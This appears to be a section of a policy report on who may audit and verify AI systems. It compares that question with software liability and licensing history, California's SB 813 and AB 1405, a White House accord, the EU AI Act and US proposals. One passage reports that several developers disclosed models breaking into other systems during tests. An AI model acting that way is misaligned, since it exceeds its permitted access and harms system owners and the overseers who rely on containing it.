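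The general rules came later, and the Therac-25 was only one of the reasons for them. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, and from 1997 the FDA required manufacturers to validate software during device design. The FDA traced 242 of the 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. In 79 per cent of those 242, the fault came from a change made after the product first went on sale. A rule that covered only the first release would have missed most of these faults, which matters for AI models that developers update every few months.

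The FDA regulates the device, so it does not need to decide who counts as a professional tester. Aviation regulators work similarly. This approach suits AI in a medical device or an aircraft, but a general-purpose model does not belong to one industry, so no existing regulator is clearly responsible for it.

### Why courts seldom recognised software malpractice

A doctor who treats a patient carelessly can be sued for malpractice, which means failing to meet the standard of a competent member of the profession. Dissatisfied software customers usually have to rely on the contract instead, which vendors write to exclude most promises and limit what the customer can recover. Negligence law often doesn't help either, because in many American states it does not cover purely financial losses, which are the only kind most software faults cause.

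Some customers tried to sue for "computer malpractice". In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey refused to recognize the claim, reasoning that a job does not carry greater liability just because it is technically complex and important to business. Another New Jersey federal court did the same in *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992). It explained that professionals owe a higher duty partly because their professions and state licensing rules impose higher standards, which leads clients to trust them more than they would an ordinary seller. Software workers were not licensed, so they did not face malpractice liability, which gave them less reason to seek licensing.

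In at least one exception, *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Ernst & Whinney, an accounting firm that had helped a company choose a computer system. The court accepted that a professional standard of care applied, and the firm's own guidelines, which drew on standards from the accountants' association, counted against it. The standards were for accountants' consulting work, not software testing, but the case shows that courts can use a voluntary document to judge negligence. Cem Kaner feared that they would use ISO 29119 this way.

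A 2024 European Union directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, takes a different route by treating software as a product. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the producer was careless, so courts do not have to decide whether programmers are professionals.

### Eighty-one candidates in five years

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers became the first board in the United States to recognise software engineering as a field it would license. No exam in the subject existed yet, so experienced applicants could qualify on their record. Most programmers could keep working without a licence, because engineering laws generally exempt employees who work on their employer's products.

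The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) opposed licensing in May 1999 because its council thought it premature and unlikely to make software better or more reliable. Knowledge of how to build reliable software was too unsettled to test in an exam, so a licence could give the public false confidence. Existing engineering exams also covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers need. A separate ACM task force on safety-critical software opposed licensing there too. Its members included John Knight, Leveson and Kaner, so some of the people who had studied software failures most closely did not think a licence would prevent them.

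Supporters, including the IEEE Computer Society, carried on and helped create an exam. NCEES, the council that runs American engineering exams, first offered it in April 2013. By 2018 it had held the exam five times, for a total of 81 candidates. It gave the exam for the last time in April 2019.

ISTQB issued more than a million certificates to testers without legal backing, because employers recognised them and candidates needed only to pass a short exam. The engineering licence normally required an accredited degree, four years of experience and two long exams, and most employers did not ask for it. If lawmakers want a licence to matter, they have to reserve some work for licence holders.

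### Who may verify AI in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws about AI assessors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a status called *independent verification organisation*, or IVO. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for the status and procedures for revoking it.

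A company, university, non-profit group or individual can apply. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise and whether the companies they assess control them. Assessors may charge those companies market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that this restriction on fees is not enough, because an auditor paid a flat fee still wants the company to hire it again.

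SB 813 does not oblige any developer to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. But if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the law treats the fact that the system was audited to a standard identified under the law as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers may therefore want an audit for the same reason that companies like to show a court they followed an ISO standard.

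The second law, AB 1405, has more force but starts a year later. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the definition as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That seems to include checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that California already makes it publish, but probably not testing whether a model can break into a server. Much of what this report calls AI evaluation may therefore stay outside the law.

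Registration requires no exam. An auditor gives its name, contact details, certificates, a description of up to 500 words and an operating procedure that names the standards it uses. It must also give the basis for any claims about how accurate its methods are. After that it has to follow rules on the work itself:

- It may not audit anything it designed or operated for the client.
- It may not assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
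- The people on the audit must have the necessary skills between them, which fits the view of many of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed, that competence belongs to a team.
- The report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor did not examine, and any important gaps in access.

The report goes to the company that ordered the audit, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. A customer can find an auditor's certificates on the registry but may never see its findings. If the auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the matter to the Attorney General.

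Some rules became weaker before the bill passed. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) preserves an earlier text, which barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. It also omits the earlier requirement that auditors describe their procedures in enough detail for an outsider to judge them.

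The law gives accountants an easier route than machine-learning researchers, who have to register and follow the new rules in full. A licensed accountant who follows the profession's own standards counts as meeting the law's rules on reports and independence, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints. In Abbott's terms, accountants have persuaded a legislature that their existing knowledge fits a new task.

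### What SB 813 lost

The original 2025 version of SB 813 went much further. It offered protection from lawsuits to developers certified by private bodies, which it then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations.

| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | What a developer would gain in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | A defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
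| After the April 2025 hearing | The Attorney General | A presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut with evidence |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No presumption |
| September 2026, as signed | The Government Operations Agency | An audit counts as relevant evidence |

The bill's sponsor was Fathom, the non-profit campaign group. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee, described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". Fathom had told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified, including itself. Under the original bill, it might therefore have become one of a few bodies able to grant companies protection from lawsuits.

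The case for the bill does not depend on Fathom's motives. The bill's author argued that independent experts could adapt standards faster than the state could. Academics and other AI experts wrote that nobody could foresee what AI would be able to do, so government agencies would struggle to regulate it in the usual way. Legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to accept checks that the state was not ready to require.

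The committee's staff thought the protection would do harm. They imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The staff also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, as auditors did in Gujarat. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members would lose work if victims could not sue, pointed out that a court could already take a company's compliance with good standards into account. The final law was close to that position.

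The author removed the presumption when rebuilding the bill around a commission. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows the change in its digests of successive versions, and California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) still listed Fathom as the bill's source. Without the presumption, the sponsor could gain much less from the bill.

The signed law also dropped the proposed commission, which was to write two sets of standards by June 2026, one for minimum compliance and another for developers who went well beyond it. In California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Alliance for Secure AI praised the commission because a standing body could update technical rules that would go out of date in a statute. In the same analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine,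 transport, finance and all the other fields. The signed law has working groups to help identify standards, but it does not divide the standards into two tiers.

### Auditors without compulsory audits

California now has rules for auditors but no general requirement to have an audit. Earlier versions of the state's frontier AI law and its companion chatbot law required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement from both before they passed. As of July 2026, the Assembly committee knew of no California law that required independent audits of AI systems.

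Business groups had argued that such audits were premature. In a letter on AB 1405, several of them called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards, rules of conduct and resources. The Business Software Alliance made a similar complaint in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Yet these groups also opposed the registry, which was meant to supply some of what they said was missing. They may have wanted stronger credentials than a registry offers, or expected compulsory audits to follow once auditors existed.

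Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI welcomed the laws too, but would prefer a federal requirement. The British roadmap also starts with the assessors. If no requirement follows, the status of verifier could be dropped, as the software engineering exam was. AB 1405 is better placed because it reserves a kind of work for listed firms, but the state may still end up running an expensive list of firms with little to do. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year.

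### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies agreed that developers should have four layers of checks on their most advanced models.

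Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. A separate internal team checks that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord also covers models that break into other systems, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that this had happened during tests.

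These incidents led to a promise that Trump called morally binding, rather than an order from a regulator like the one that followed the Therac-25 accidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that each company could still define the scope and scale of its own oversight.

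Auditors had a more specific complaint. Desai, who runs an assurance firm, pointed out that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise with a narrow review by a firm that had helped design its controls, or with a thorough review by a firm it had no ties to. She wanted minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside checks on the quality of audits. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor added that such rules would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones, which is Akerlof's argument about used cars. Both auditors would profit from the rules they propose, but their reading of the accord is correct.

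The accord could still matter in court. Six of the industry's most important companies have agreed in writing that a developer needs an outside assessor. If one of them did not use one and its model caused harm, the victims' lawyer would surely quote the accord, much as the plaintiffs in *Diversified Graphics* used the accounting firm's own guidelines.

### Europe's panel and the federal proposals

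Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can carry out the required evaluations themselves. But a 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, calls for outside evaluators in most cases. It makes exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

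The Act also sets up a scientific panel of up to 60 members to advise the Commission. Members must have expertise in AI and be independent of every AI developer. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the Union, it can send the Commission a formal alert. The Commission can then evaluate the model, appoint outside experts to help, and demand access to the model, including its source code. The developer does not choose these experts and cannot end their work by cancelling a contract. From August 2026 the Act also lets the Commission order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

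In the United States, federal review of AI models is so far voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 seeks access to advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework for these reviews was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not tell what a model had to do to pass. That month, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to make the framework public, in a letter released by ARI (2026).

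Two proposals in Congress would create more formal arrangements. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) aims to establish standards, metrics and evaluation tools. The House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. Under the draft, a federal centre would license verification organisations, and large developers of frontier models would have to hire one twice a year and give it unredacted records. The centre could suspend a licence and refer a developer to the Attorney General. Software testing never had a licence tied to work that the law required someone to buy.

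Illinois was the first to go part of the way toward making AI evaluation binding. In May 2026 its legislature passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. By July the governor had signalled that he would sign it.

| Rule | Does it compel an assessment? | Does it compel a qualified assessor? | Does it compel action on the findings? |
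|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Only for those who want the state's designation | No |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | No | Partly, through registration and rules on independence and skill | No |
| White House accord | No, but the companies promise one | No | No, but the companies promise to fix problems |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by the developer | For the scientific panel, but not for the developer's own testers | Yes, if the Commission orders it |
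| Illinois SB 315, as passed by the legislature | Yes, every year | Partly, through general auditing standards and disclosure of conflicts | Not directly |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Yes, twice a year | Yes, through a federal licence | Through referral to the Attorney General |

The last column is the emptiest, and the Therac-25 suggests it matters a great deal. AECL had reports of overdoses for months and kept the machine in use until the FDA declared it defective and repeatedly rejected the company's plans to fix it. An audit would not have helped those patients if the company had been free to ignore it.

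In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the law should require a qualified third party to test frontier models, a rule that would bind his own company. He used aircraft regulation as his example and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that falls short. An aviation regulator, however, relies on written requirements for what an aircraft must withstand when it refuses one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A regulator with the power to block a model would have to decide which results justified doing so, and defend that decision against a developer with strong reasons to dispute the test.
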